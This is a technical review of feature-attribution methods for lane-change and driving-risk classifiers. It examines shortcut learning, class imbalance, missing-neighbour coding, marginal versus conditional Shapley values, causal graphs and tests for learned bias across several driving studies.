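A pattern from the dominant site could have a large influence on the model. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, studied linear networks trained on data that fall into clusters. In the simplest case, with perpendicular cluster centres at distance 1 from the origin and the same variance σ² in every cluster, the weight on the direction of a cluster with share π of the data is:

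w = π / (σ² + π)

With σ² = 1, a cluster with 60% of the data gets a weight of 0.38 and one with 10% gets 0.09. With σ² = 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.91, so the larger cluster's advantage almost disappears. Traffic varies a lot within each site, so the first case is more relevant, but a real lane-change model is not linear.

*Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) gives direct evidence of memorised locations in another kind of driving model. It examined models that plan a vehicle's path, mostly from camera images. In a standard benchmark, 89.6% of the test scenes lie within four metres of a training scene. The researchers trained each model once on the original data and once on data from separate areas, then compared the two versions on 7,941 scenes that neither had seen.

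A model called DiffusionDrive had a driving score of 87.5 with the original training data and 81.4 with the separate areas. The gap was 6.9 points at places that an original training drive had passed in the same direction, and 0.7 points elsewhere. These models had to recognise a place from its appearance, whereas Abouras and Elias's model receives the coordinates directly.

Position can also be useful for better reasons. The y coordinate shows which lane the target is in and can show its direction of travel, while changes in y between frames show sideways drift. In highD's pictures y increases downwards, so a falling y means a move to the left for vehicles driving towards the right of the picture, but a move to the right for those driving the other way. De Cristofaro and colleagues remove this ambiguity by reversing the signs for one direction. Abouras and Elias don't mention doing so, and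 without it their model would need to know which carriageway a vehicle is on to tell left from right.

### Unscaled inputs

The ranking might also reflect the units of the inputs. All 45 entries are in metres, so none is a speed or an acceleration. In the first row of the printed highD track, x is 167 and y is 12, while the speed along the road is 34 and the accelerations are below 0.5. If Abouras and Elias used such values without rescaling, the inputs in metres may have had an advantage.

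This could happen because the model actually relies more on large inputs, or because the attribution method gives them higher scores, as gradient × input can do with a baseline of zero. Plain gradients would tend to give large inputs lower scores.

Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) provide evidence for the first possibility in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*. They trained small networks on artificial data with two useful features and classes of equal size. One feature alone predicted the class correctly 90% of the time and the other 85%. When they made the weaker feature 64 times as large, the networks relied on it more than the best possible classifier would. Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

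Scale can't fully explain the ranking, however. In the printed row, speed along the road is almost three times as large as y, yet y appears 14 times in the ranking and speed never appears. An input's spread across the data also matters, so a single row isn't enough to determine how much scale affects the ranking.

Both hypotheses could be true, since large coordinates could make it easier for a model to memorise locations. Testing the model at sites left out of training would help check whether it has memorised locations, and retraining it with rescaled inputs would show whether the units matter.

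### What the paper leaves out

Abouras and Elias write only that they "recorded and observed" the influential features during training. They omit several details, which limits what readers can conclude from the lists.

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Attribution method | Methods respond differently to units and to correlated inputs |
| Scores | First and fifteenth place could be almost equal or far apart |
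| Signs | A long distance could raise or lower the score for a class |
| Repeat runs | The order could change with another random seed |
| Input scaling | Readers cannot check whether large units inflated the ranking |
| Dataset and horizon | The ranking could describe any of eight three-class models |
| Missing-neighbour code | A "distance" could mainly show that no vehicle is there |

The ranking probably describes a highD model, because its feature names use "preceding" and "following", as highD does, while exiD uses "lead" and "rear". However, the researchers may have renamed the exiD columns to match. If the ranking does describe a highD model, it gives no information about the ramps that are the paper's main subject.

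HighD marks an absent neighbour with the ID 0. If the software then placed the missing neighbour at the point (0, 0), its distance would be the target vehicle's own distance from the corner of the picture, which is 167 metres for the vehicle in the printed row. Some of the 19 neighbour entries could therefore encode the target's position. This is speculation, but the published description doesn't rule it out.

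### Class imbalance and the list of suspects

Abouras and Elias ranked the features of a balanced model only, so their ranking can't show whether imbalance caused a preference. To find out, they would have had to train the same network on both the natural and the balanced class proportions, with several seeds each, and compare the rankings. Hermann and colleagues' networks also developed their preferences on balanced data, so a strong preference is not in itself a sign of imbalance.

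The ranking also doesn't prove that imbalance is harmless. Balancing equalises the number of windows per class but adds no new lane changes, so the model may still have learned patterns peculiar to the recorded ones. Abouras and Elias don't say whether they discarded lane-keeping windows or repeated lane-change windows, and the choice can affect what a model learns.

The ranking is still useful as a list of features to check for learned bias. The target's own position should be checked first, because it dominates all three lists and its coordinates have no meaning on a new road. An analyst could retrain the model without x and y, or replace them with the distance to the lane markings, and test it at a new site. The model by Nejadhossein Qasemabadi and colleagues was fairly accurate without position inputs, at least for detecting a change at the moment it happens.

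Among the neighbouring vehicles, the left following, left preceding and right preceding ones have the most entries in the ranking. Drivers have good reasons to pay attention to all three. The distance to the right preceding vehicle ranks fifth for "keep" and ninth for "right". These ranks justify testing whether the model treats a short gap there as evidence of an exit, but they don't show which of the two classes a short gap favours, because the ranking omits whether each feature's effect is positive or negative.

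## What have other driving studies found about the influence of neighbours?

Like Abouras and Elias, most other driving studies find that models rely heavily on the target vehicle's own motion, but their findings differ on which neighbouring vehicles matter. Much of the difference probably comes from how the researchers selected examples, coded missing neighbours and defined the classes. Several studies also present their rankings as findings about drivers, although attribution scores describe only a model.

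### Cars, vans and trucks on Dutch motorways

In *Unraveling Gap Selection Process during Discretionary Lane Changing by Vehicle Class* (2022), Sharma, Van Lint and colleagues used helicopter video of 14 motorway sites in the Netherlands, all near on-ramps, off-ramps or weaving sections. They included only vehicles that stayed on the main carriageway and either kept their lane or moved one lane to the left.

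Sharma and colleagues trained a separate recurrent network for each type of vehicle. Each network takes up to 20 seconds of motion in half-second steps. Its 19 features describe the target vehicle, the gap and speed difference between it and each of four neighbours (preceding, following, left preceding and left following), and the road layout. To rank the features, they averaged the absolute gradients over all time steps and test examples.

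| Vehicle | Keep | Change left | Recall, keep | Recall, change | Three highest-ranked features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 2,803 | 844 | 89.7% | 87.1% | Own speed, own acceleration, speed difference to left following |
| Vans | 898 | 182 | 83.1% | 85.0% | Gap to preceding, gap to left preceding, off-ramp |
| Trucks | 2,103 | 123 | 82.0% | 92.3% | Own speed, gap to preceding, off-ramp |

The truck results are based on very few lane changes. The test set was a tenth of the data, so the recall of 92.31% fits 12 out of 13 lane changes, which gives a 95% confidence interval from 64% to almost 100%. The model also wrongly predicted lane changes for about 38 of some 210 lane-keeping trucks, so only about a quarter of its predicted lane changes were real. Since lane-keeping trucks made up about 94% of the test examples, the ranking for trucks mostly describes how the model responds to lane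 keeping.

Sharma and colleagues coded each missing neighbour as having a gap of 250 metres and a speed of 0 metres per second, which affects the feature ranking for cars. The speed difference to a missing neighbour equals the target's own speed, which is 28 metres per second at 100 km/h, while real neighbours usually differ by much less. The third-ranked feature for cars, the speed difference to the left following vehicle, therefore duplicates the first-ranked feature, the target's own speed, whenever that vehicle is absent.

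A filter may have had a larger effect on the rank of the gap to the preceding vehicle. Sharma and colleagues removed lane-keeping vehicles whose time to collision fell below four seconds, which they considered aggressive driving, but they describe no such filter for vehicles that changed lane. In the remaining data, every vehicle that falls below this threshold goes on to change lane, whereas on a real road some of these drivers would brake and stay in their lane. Because the sampling depends on a neighbour's gap and speed as well as on the class, the log-odds identity no longer guarantees that the weights are correct. The filter could have raised the gap's rank for vans and trucks, by an amount that depends on how many vehicles it removed.

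The length of a sequence may also indicate its class. A lane-change sequence ends when the vehicle starts to drift sideways. More than 95% of the truck drivers who changed lane did so within the first 20 seconds, so most of these sequences are shorter than that. A truck that stays in lane at 25 metres per second takes 40 seconds to cross a one-kilometre site, so its sequence is complete. The network skips the empty steps, but its memory could still reflect how many steps it has processed. A gradient ranking cannot show this because length is not a feature.

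Off-ramps may rank high for vans and trucks partly because of how the features were scaled. Sharma and colleagues standardised the continuous features but entered the type of site as 0 or 1. Three of the 14 sites are off-ramps, so if the examples are spread evenly over the sites, the off-ramp feature has a standard deviation of 0.41. Standardising it too would cut its score by more than half.

### Lane-change models on German motorways

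Missing neighbours were also prominent in *Traffic Scene-Informed Attribution of Autonomous Driving Decisions*, where Shi and colleagues explained a left lane change from highD. Their three-class model takes 448 inputs, made up of seven summary statistics of eight quantities for each of eight vehicles. For an absent vehicle, they entered an infinite headway and a position of zero.

The largest contributions came from the target's own speed, the left preceding vehicle's speed and headway, the position of the right following vehicle, and the absence of left following, left alongside and right alongside vehicles. Shi and colleagues consider this close to human intuition. Two empty positions on the left are good reasons to move left, but it is less clear why an empty position on the right should matter. The left preceding vehicle's headway was often infinite because no vehicle was recorded in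 front of it. In highD, that can mean that the vehicle in front had already left the camera's view.

Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero would have missed part of this, because it always gives a score of zero to a position coded as zero, however strongly the model responds to that position. Shi and colleagues search for baselines that allow empty positions to receive a score.

Han, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Prediction of lane-changing behavior integrating multi-vehicle style perception and interaction features*, also used highD. They clustered drivers into styles and added these styles to the inputs of an LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for local patterns in a sequence. The LSTM reached its highest F1, 99.26%, with a two-second window. In the SHAP analysis, vehicle length, the share of trucks, traffic density and the target driver's style together contributed 11.08%.

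Han and colleagues identify the features in their ranking by number. With a two-second window, the top three account for 19.4%, 14.3% and 9.5% of the total contribution. The order changes with the window length, and one of the features describing vehicle length, traffic flow and driving style ranks sixth at two seconds, second at 2.5 seconds and seventh at five seconds. Adding driving style raised the LSTM's F1 for seven of the nine window lengths but lowered the convolutional network's F1 for eight.

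*Explaining a Machine-Learning Lane Change Model With Maximum Entropy Shapley Values* (2023) addresses a problem with standard SHAP scores that is worse when classes are unbalanced. The scores measure how features move a prediction away from the average prediction. If the model gives lane keeping a probability of 99% on average and 98% in some window, the "keep lane" scores for that window sum to −1 percentage point, even though the model confidently predicts lane keeping.

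The paper instead starts from maximum entropy, where every class is equally likely. With three classes, the scores in this example would sum to about +65 points. The sum for the predicted class can never be negative, because the most probable of three classes has a probability of at least one third. This starting point makes single explanations easier to read, but it determines only the sum of the scores, so the ranking of neighbours still depends on how the method divides it. The paper applies its method to a tree-based model and attributes wrong predictions either to defects in the model or to a lack of similar training examples.

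Wehner and colleagues do not give an overall ranking for each class, because they designed their explanations for a driver on the road. Their data came live from cameras along the motorway between Munich and its airport, and their model predicts lane changes up to 2.5 seconds ahead. Its inputs describe the six nearest vehicles, whatever their positions, so the same input can describe a left following vehicle in one window and a preceding vehicle in the next. Averaging each input's scores over many windows would therefore give little information about any particular neighbour. The model also receives absolute positions, so it could memorise locations, like Abouras and Elias's model.

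For each vehicle, Wehner and colleagues add up the relevance over time and combine it into two scores, one for movement and one for position. They divide the movement score by three and the position score by four, the number of inputs in each group. If the movement inputs have a total relevance of 1.0 and the position inputs 1.2, the averages are 0.33 and 0.30, so movement ranks higher despite its smaller total.

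### Models that ignore their neighbours

Neighbours can also rank low because a model hardly uses them. In *You Mostly Walk Alone*, Makansi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021) studied models that predict the path of a pedestrian, vehicle or athlete. They used Shapley values to measure how much each neighbour, taken as a whole, improved the accuracy of the prediction. To remove a neighbour, they cut its connection to the target inside the network, so they did not need a code to mark it as missing.

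For each scene, they took the contribution of the most helpful neighbour, and then averaged these values over all scenes:

social interaction score = E[maxⱼ φⱼ]

Taking the maximum favours neighbours, since the largest of several random values tends to be positive. Even so, the score was close to zero on two datasets made up mostly of pedestrians and on nuScenes, a collection of more than 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. A random road user added from another time or place contributed about as much as the real neighbours did. The result was different for SportVU, a set of tracked basketball games. The table shows the error at the end of the predicted path for the best of several predictions.

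| Model | nuScenes, with neighbours | nuScenes, without | SportVU, with neighbours | SportVU, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++ | 0.77 | 0.77 | 5.31 | 8.98 |
| Trajectron++Edge | 0.43 | 0.44 | 5.22 | 11.18 |

Makansi and colleagues' variant of Trajectron++, Trajectron++Edge, has a separate connection for each neighbour. Both models could learn from neighbours when the data made neighbours useful enough for prediction, so the low scores on nuScenes are probably because road users in that dataset rarely affect each other's paths.

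These results do not show that lane-change classifiers also ignore their neighbours. The models date from 2020 and 2021 and predict paths, for which continuing the previous motion usually works well. An average over all scenes can also hide the influence of a neighbour that matters in only one scene in a hundred, which is about how rare lane changes are in highD. A neighbour can also change a model's predictions without improving them on average, so an analyst looking for learned biases would need attribution scores for the output as well as for the accuracy.

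### Risk levels and the rules behind the labels

Two studies from the National Technical University of Athens classify driving by risk and show how a feature ranking can simply recover the rule that produced the labels. In *Identifying Dangerous Driving Behaviour through Big Data and Machine Learning Techniques*, Kamvoussioras, Garefalakis and colleagues (2026) recorded 36 drivers in a simulator and divided their trips into 30-second intervals. They labelled 60% of the intervals "normal", 36% "dangerous" and 4% "avoidable accident", then balanced the training data with artificial examples.

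The label depends only on the highest speed in the interval, not on neighbouring vehicles. Up to 80% of the speed limit is "normal", up to 120% is "dangerous", and anything above that is "avoidable accident". Where the limit is 90 km/h, the boundaries are 72 and 108 km/h, so a driver who drives at exactly the limit is labelled "dangerous".

Kamvoussioras and colleagues trained models on two sets of features. With the set that included mean speed, SHAP ranked speed first, and higher speeds pushed the prediction towards greater risk, as expected given that speed defines the classes. With the other set, which included the variability of speed but not its mean, time to collision with the preceding vehicle ranked first, and headway was important for the two riskier classes. The models probably used information about the preceding vehicle as a substitute for mean speed, because time to collision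 depends on how fast the target is travelling.

The first set also included distance travelled. If this means the distance covered in each interval, it is another measure of speed. If it means the distance since the start of the trip, it helps reveal the speed limit, which changed at fixed points along each simulated route. Either way, it helps a model reconstruct the rule. The random forest's average F1 was 91% with this set and 83% with the other.

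Roukos, Garefalakis and colleagues tried to avoid this problem in *Predicting Driver Behaviour in a Cross-Country Naturalistic Driving Study*, which used recordings of 813 trips in Belgium and 3,317 in the United Kingdom. They say they excluded the variables that directly defined the labels. But they also say the labels took account of harsh driving events and the driver's physiological state, and eight of the nine features they list describe harsh events or the interval between heartbeats, so it is unclear how completely they removed the overlap between features and labels.

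Mean speed and compliance with the speed limit ranked highest in both countries, although compliance is not among the listed features. Harsh braking and acceleration mattered more in Belgium, and the interval between heartbeats more in the United Kingdom. None of the nine listed features describes a neighbouring vehicle, so this ranking cannot show whether neighbours affect risk.

### Does a ranking describe the model or the driver?

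Many of these papers draw conclusions about people directly from a model's ranking. Sharma and colleagues write that car drivers "highly value" their own motion and their interactions with surrounding vehicles. They also conclude that truck drivers use about six seconds of past information, because that period accounts for three quarters of the truck model's total gradient.

In *On Trustworthy Decision-Making Process of Human Drivers*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained an LSTM to predict the path of the merging vehicle in 796 merges from a congested Chinese motorway ramp. They treated the features with high SHAP values as the ones drivers use to decide, and interpreted changes in these values during the merge as changes in the drivers' uncertainty. But a path becomes easier to predict as the vehicle approaches the lane boundary, so the model's scores could become more concentrated even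 if the driver's perception stayed the same.

The Athens simulator study shows why the distinction matters. When the researchers changed the inputs, the most important factor changed from speed to time-to-collision. The drivers, trips and labels were the same for both sets of features, so what the drivers paid attention to cannot have changed. Similarly, in Han and colleagues' study, the same information about driving style helped one network and generally hurt the other.

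Pedestrians and drivers clearly notice each other, so the small scores in *You Mostly Walk Alone* should not be read as facts about people. Makansi and colleagues warn that a small score cannot rule out a causal influence, because the model may have failed to learn it. They treat a positive score as a sign of causal influence only under further assumptions, including that no unrecorded factor affects both the neighbour and the target.

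A ranking can still suggest a hypothesis about drivers. To support that hypothesis, researchers would need evidence from outside the model, such as a simulator experiment that varies one gap and keeps everything else the same. The Athens simulator had eye-tracking equipment that could have shown whether drivers looked at the vehicle ahead, but the classifiers did not use eye-tracking data.

### Comparing the rankings

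The studies that rank individual inputs or vehicles, together with the one by Abouras and Elias, give the following picture.

| Study | What the scores explain | Method | Highest-ranked input | Most prominent neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abouras and Elias | Left, keep and right | Not stated | Own position | Left following, left preceding, right preceding |
| Sharma and colleagues, cars | Change left or keep | Mean absolute gradient | Own speed | Left following |
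| Sharma and colleagues, vans | Change left or keep | Mean absolute gradient | Gap to preceding | Preceding, left preceding |
| Sharma and colleagues, trucks | Change left or keep | Mean absolute gradient | Own speed | Preceding |
| Shi and colleagues, highD | One left change | Gradients along a path | Own speed | Left preceding, empty positions |
| Makansi and colleagues, nuScenes | Accuracy of the predicted path | Shapley values | Own past path | None |
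| Kamvoussioras and colleagues, with mean speed | Risk level | SHAP | Own mean speed | Preceding |

The target's own motion or position ranks first in every row except the one for vans. This agreement is fairly convincing because the data and methods differ so much, but the way researchers divide the inputs exaggerates it. Suppose a model has six features for the target and 24 for its neighbours, and the neighbours account for 60% of the total contribution. If each group's share is spread evenly, each neighbour feature gets 2.5% and each target feature gets 6.7%. The six target features then rank highest, even though the neighbours contribute more in total.

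The studies show no similar agreement about which neighbour matters most. The preceding and left preceding vehicles appear in several rows, which makes sense for drivers who want to overtake. But the rankings come from different classes, input codes and attribution methods, so a higher rank in one study does not mean a stronger influence than a lower rank in another. Sharma and colleagues' models had no inputs for vehicles on the right and were given no lane changes to the right, so their results neither support nor contradict the suspicion that a classifier misuses the gap to the right preceding vehicle.

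## When does a per-class ranking mislead?

A per-class ranking can mislead when input features overlap, as the gap, closing speed and time to collision do. A model can get the same information from different features, so the ranking depends on which of them training happened to favour. This is one likely reason driving studies disagree about which neighbouring vehicle matters most. A ranking can mislead even if the features are independent, because a feature's score is a poor guide to what would happen if the feature changed. Analysts also tend to miss biases they weren't already looking for.

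### Features that duplicate each other

In an invented recording, every target vehicle is closing in on the preceding vehicle at 5 metres per second. The gap g, in metres, is therefore always five times the time to collision T, in seconds. Two models have the following contrasts between left and keep:

Model A: 4 − 0.08g − 0.1T

Model B: 4 − 0.02g − 0.4T

Both models equal 4 − 0.5T when g = 5T, so they agree in every recorded window. The scores below are for a window with a gap of 30 metres and a time to collision of 6 seconds, measured against background averages of 50 metres and 10 seconds.

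| Feature | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Gap | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Time to collision | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Sum | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Both rankings describe their models correctly, but the difference between them would matter on another road. If the target is 60 metres behind and closing at 15 metres per second, T is 4 seconds. Model A's contrast is then −1.2, which favours lane keeping, and Model B's is +1.2, which favours a left change. The recorded data contain no evidence about which model is right.

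Real closing speeds vary, so training can usually tell these two features apart to some extent. But if the model also receives the closing speed c, there is an overlap that no amount of data can remove. Whenever the target is closing in,

log T = log g − log c

For a model that takes these logarithms as inputs, adding k(log T − log g + log c) to a logit therefore changes no prediction, for any k, but it does change the ranking. A contrast of −2 log T depends only on time to collision, while −2 log g + 2 log c gives the same number without using it. Data from a new road could not distinguish these two models, because the software computes T from g and c everywhere. The sum of the three signed scores is the same in both models, so reporting that sum is safer than interpreting the order of the three features.

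Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when features overlap, a ranking cannot follow each trained model's own scores, stay the same when the model is retrained, and decide every pair of features all at once. If the gap scores higher than time to collision in one training run and lower in another, any fixed order of the two contradicts one of the runs. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed.

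The problem can be worse for boosted trees such as LightGBM's, because the feature that the first tree uses absorbs much of the signal it shares with others. Caraker and colleagues derive that the importances of two features with correlation ρ differ by a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²), which is 5.3 at ρ = 0.9. They measured lower ratios at that correlation, from 1.3 to 2.5 depending on tree depth. They suggest averaging SHAP values over 25 or more retrained models, which leaves interchangeable features roughly tied. This average describes the training procedure more than the model in use, as does any comparison of retrained models. The theorem does not rule out a complete and faithful ranking for that one model.

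### Marginal and conditional Shapley values

Shapley values depend on how the software fills in the features that are still unknown. The two common methods can give very different scores when features carry overlapping information.

Marginal Shapley values take the unknown features from random background windows, regardless of the known ones. Conditional Shapley values take them only from windows whose known features match those of the window being explained. If the known gap is 30 metres, the marginal method may combine it with a time to collision of 10 seconds from another window, while the conditional method uses only times to collision that occur with 30-metre gaps.

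The marginal method can therefore test the model on impossible traffic. For example, a gap of 30 metres, a closing speed of 5 metres per second and a time to collision of 10 seconds cannot occur together. If the method combines the left alongside vehicle's position from one window with the left preceding vehicle's position from another, the two cars may overlap. A linear model handles such inputs like any others, but a neural network was not trained on anything like them, so its output could be almost arbitrary. That output still affects the scores.

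Conditional values avoid impossible traffic situations but can credit a feature that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives an example with two features that are always equal and are 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's output is the first feature. When both features are 1, the marginal scores are 1/2 for the first and 0 for the second, but the conditional scores are 1/4 for each. The second feature gets credit because knowing its value reveals the value of the first.

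The same thing happens with Models A and B. In the recorded traffic, the gap and the time to collision determine each other, so each feature has a conditional score of 1.0 in both models. An analyst could not tell from these scores that the two models make opposite predictions at a higher closing speed.

Janzing and colleagues argue that marginal values are the right choice in general. In their view, attribution should identify what causes the model's output, and the only causes are the numbers fed into the model. Changing one input does not change the others, even if the corresponding quantities always change together on the road. They point out that the original SHAP paper defined its scores conditionally and used the marginal calculation only as an approximation, and they consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong.

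Another comparison of the two methods used linear models, and the marginal scores had smaller errors. But the correct score was defined as the weight times the feature's distance from its mean, which is exactly the marginal value for a linear model. The experiment therefore shows how much the two methods can differ, but not which one is right.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. In one experiment, they trained a model to predict loan defaults and replaced each applicant's highest-scoring features with average values. The predicted risk fell much faster when they chose the features by marginal values. (For a linear model this is almost guaranteed, since marginal values measure the effect of exactly that replacement.)

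Another experiment used attributions to learn about the world, in this case which genes affect a drug response. It combined real gene measurements from leukaemia patients with a simulated response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. The first model was a linear one that tends to pick one gene from each correlated group and ignore the others. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values because they also credited the ignored genes. A second model, which spread its weights over correlated genes, did about as well with marginal values and took seconds to fit, while the conditional calculation took six hours.

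Chen and colleagues also describe a use for the supposed flaw in conditional values. They trained a model to predict deaths from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index was not an input, but it received a substantial conditional score because it is correlated with the inputs. A driving analyst could likewise compute a conditional score for the distance to the next exit when it is not an input. A high score would show that the model's predictions vary with that distance through other features, although a simple correlation might show this too.

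*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as controversial. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third option, which uses assumptions about which features affect which others to split each feature's influence into a direct part and a part that passes through other features.

Marginal values are probably the better default for finding learned biases, because the aim is to find what a particular model relies on. The analyst can avoid some of the impossible inputs by replacing only measured quantities, such as positions and speeds, then recomputing time to collision from them. Cars could still overlap, so it would also make sense to discard combinations in which they do.

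### A causal graph of lane-change features

Manzour and colleagues try to represent the dependencies directly with a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second. They turned the measurements in highD into 47 categorical variables. Time to collision, for example, is divided at −10, 0, 4 and 15 seconds, where negative values mean that the vehicles are moving apart.

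The researchers first listed the arrows they considered impossible. For instance, a future lane change cannot influence the present gap, and time to collision cannot influence the gap from which it is calculated. They consulted a language model about some of these directions but made the final decisions themselves. The DECI (Deep End-to-end Causal Inference) algorithm then learned which of the remaining arrows the data supported. The resulting graph reproduces the known links between speed, gap and time to collision.

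The graph also serves as a three-class classifier. On recordings kept out of training, its macro-F1 was 96.3% in the last second before the crossing, 89.3% between three and four seconds before it, and 80.9% between four and five. In the last second before sideways movement began, macro-F1 was only 78.5%. Much of the accuracy close to the crossing therefore seems to come from recognising manoeuvres that have already begun.

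Manzour and colleagues measured a variable's influence by setting it to a new category and calculating how the probability of each class changed. Sideways movement had the largest effects, and all the effects described here are in sensible directions. Changing sideways movement from "centered" to "moving right" made a right change more likely and the other two classes less likely. A left change became more likely when the target was much faster than the preceding vehicle instead of travelling at a similar speed. A critical time to collision with the preceding vehicle made lane keeping less likely, and being in the rightmost lane made a right change less likely.

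They then checked some of the effects with three refutation tests. The first replaces the variable with random values, which should remove the effect. The second adds a random variable as a supposed common cause, and the third repeats the calculation on 80% of the data. Neither of these should change the effect much. The software required a binary outcome, so they combined left and right lane changes, and the table shows the change in the probability of a lane change in either direction.

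| Variable and change | Effect | Random values | Added cause | 80% of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sideways speed, centred to moving right | 0.498 | −0.001 | 0.501 | 0.505 |
| Sideways acceleration, neutral to strong right | 0.488 | −0.002 | 0.482 | 0.486 |
| Time to collision with preceding, diverging fast to critical | 0.451 | 0.002 | 0.455 | 0.445 |
| Relative speed of right alongside, much faster to similar | −0.452 | −0.001 | −0.458 | −0.455 |
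| Relative speed of preceding, similar to much faster | 0.379 | 0.000 | 0.377 | 0.370 |

These tests are easy to pass. Random values remove any association, whether causal or not, and an unrelated random variable should hardly affect an estimate from hundreds of thousands of frames. None of the three tests would detect a bias shared by most of highD, such as one from the suspected ramps near its main site. The researchers acknowledge that passing the tests does not prove causation.

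The estimated effects also depend on several assumptions. The graph must contain every important common cause, but it omits nearby exits, which can influence both the traffic on the right and the decision to change lane. The arrows must not form loops, although drivers constantly react to each other. The training data contained equal numbers of left, keep and right examples, so the same interventions would probably shift the probabilities much less in natural traffic.

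Time to collision raises a more basic difficulty. Isolating its effect from those of gap and relative speed requires comparing windows with the same gap and relative speed but different times to collision. Such windows exist here only because the categories are broad, and with exact measurements there would be none. If one category covered gaps of 20 to 40 metres and another closing speeds of 5 to 10 metres per second, the time to collision could be anywhere from 2 to 8 seconds. Its estimated effect would then partly reflect differences in gap and speed within those categories.

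The approach makes these assumptions visible, unlike an ordinary ranking. But the graph's explanations apply only to its own predictions, so they can't show which features a separate LSTM or LightGBM model relies on.

### Scores and the effect of a change

An analyst often can't tell from a high score for the gap to the right preceding vehicle whether a model would still predict "change right" if that gap were longer. For a model with only one feature, the Shapley value is the output minus the average output. Suppose that feature is the gap. If the output is 0.5 above average and constant between 25 and 45 metres, a gap of 35 metres has a score of 0.5, although changing it by up to 10 metres would have no effect. If the output changes steeply at 35 metres but equals the average there, the score is zero.

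Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this problem extends to all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. If the type of model is flexible enough to represent simple piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks are, then for any score and any behaviour near the example, there is a model that has both. The score alone therefore cannot guarantee a better answer than random guessing about whether a small change to the feature would move the output, or in which direction.

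The theorem concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real networks on five tabular and three image datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all the tests. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

Some of the poor results probably come from how the tests used the scores. One test relied on the assumption that increasing a feature with a high positive score would raise the output. This assumption can fail even for a linear model. In Model A, the short gap has a score of +1.6, but a longer gap would lower the output. An analyst who plots the scores of many windows against the gap would see the correct direction. The theorem applies to a single score for a single window, so the plot can contain information that the score lacks.

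The results also help explain why methods disagree, as they did in the six-method comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite. At 35 metres on the flat stretch, the gradient is zero and the Shapley value is 0.5. Both are correct because they measure different things, so disagreement does not prove that one method has failed. Agreement is only modest reassurance, because SHAP and integrated gradients share the limitation that the theorem describes.

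Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the exact question, then running the model on many altered inputs to answer it. In one example with ten features, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. This assumes a known limit on how steeply the output can change.

### Searching for an unknown bias

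Analysts usually don't know in advance which bias a model has learned. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help in this situation. They planted a misleading signal in one class of training images, such as a hospital tag on X-rays of young children's hands. After confirming that some models relied on the signal and others did not, they compared the models' attribution maps.

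The maps highlighted the tag whether a model relied on it or ignored it. The table shows how closely the maps for tagged images matched an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task and method | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hand X-rays, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
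| Dog breeds, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |

For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched slightly better when the model did not use the tag. If driving models behave similarly, a high rank for the gap to the right preceding vehicle could easily be a false alarm. However, Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and say it is unclear whether their findings apply to time series.

They also asked 200 people to rate models from 1 (definitely don't deploy) to 5 (definitely deploy). Participants who didn't know about the planted signals gave the biased models a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation. The explanations made them more cautious, but not enough to reject the models. Among participants who knew what to look for, the median was again 3 with attribution maps. Only a method that tests for a concept chosen in advance lowered it to 2.

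This study's practical advice is to start with a specific suspicion, choose inputs that contain the suspected signal, and explain the class that the signal should favour. In the exit example, the inputs would be windows with a short gap to the right preceding vehicle, and the explanation would be for the "right" score minus the "keep" score.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations contain more information than people can see. For each planted signal, they trained 100 biased and 100 unbiased models on simple images of shapes. They then trained a separate classifier to recognise a biased model from a single explanation, and tested it on models it had not seen. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one set of images and at least 98.7% of the time on the other, compared with 50% for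 random guessing. On the second set, it was almost as accurate for images that did not contain the signal and came from unaffected classes.

Cardozo and colleagues conclude that better tools could extract this hidden information. But they trained their classifier on 70 models with the same planted signal, so the bias was unknown only to a human looking at the maps. To use the method on a driving model, researchers would first have to guess the bias and train many models that have it.

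## How can a suspected bias be tested?

The statement that unbalanced data gave a classifier a learned bias contains three claims: the model uses the suspect feature, this reliance makes its predictions worse on other roads, and class imbalance caused the reliance. Each claim needs its own experiment, because one can be true while the next is false. A model may use the distance to the left following vehicle and predict better because of it. If most of the recordings come from one site, a model may also learn to rely on a feature that fails elsewhere, even when the classes are balanced.

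| Claim | Experiment | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the feature | Edit the feature in recorded windows and rerun the model | The differences between the logits stay the same |
| The reliance does harm elsewhere | Test at new sites, with and without the feature | Removing the feature does not improve predictions there |
| Imbalance caused the reliance | Retrain with different class shares | The reliance stays the same |

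### Randomising the weights

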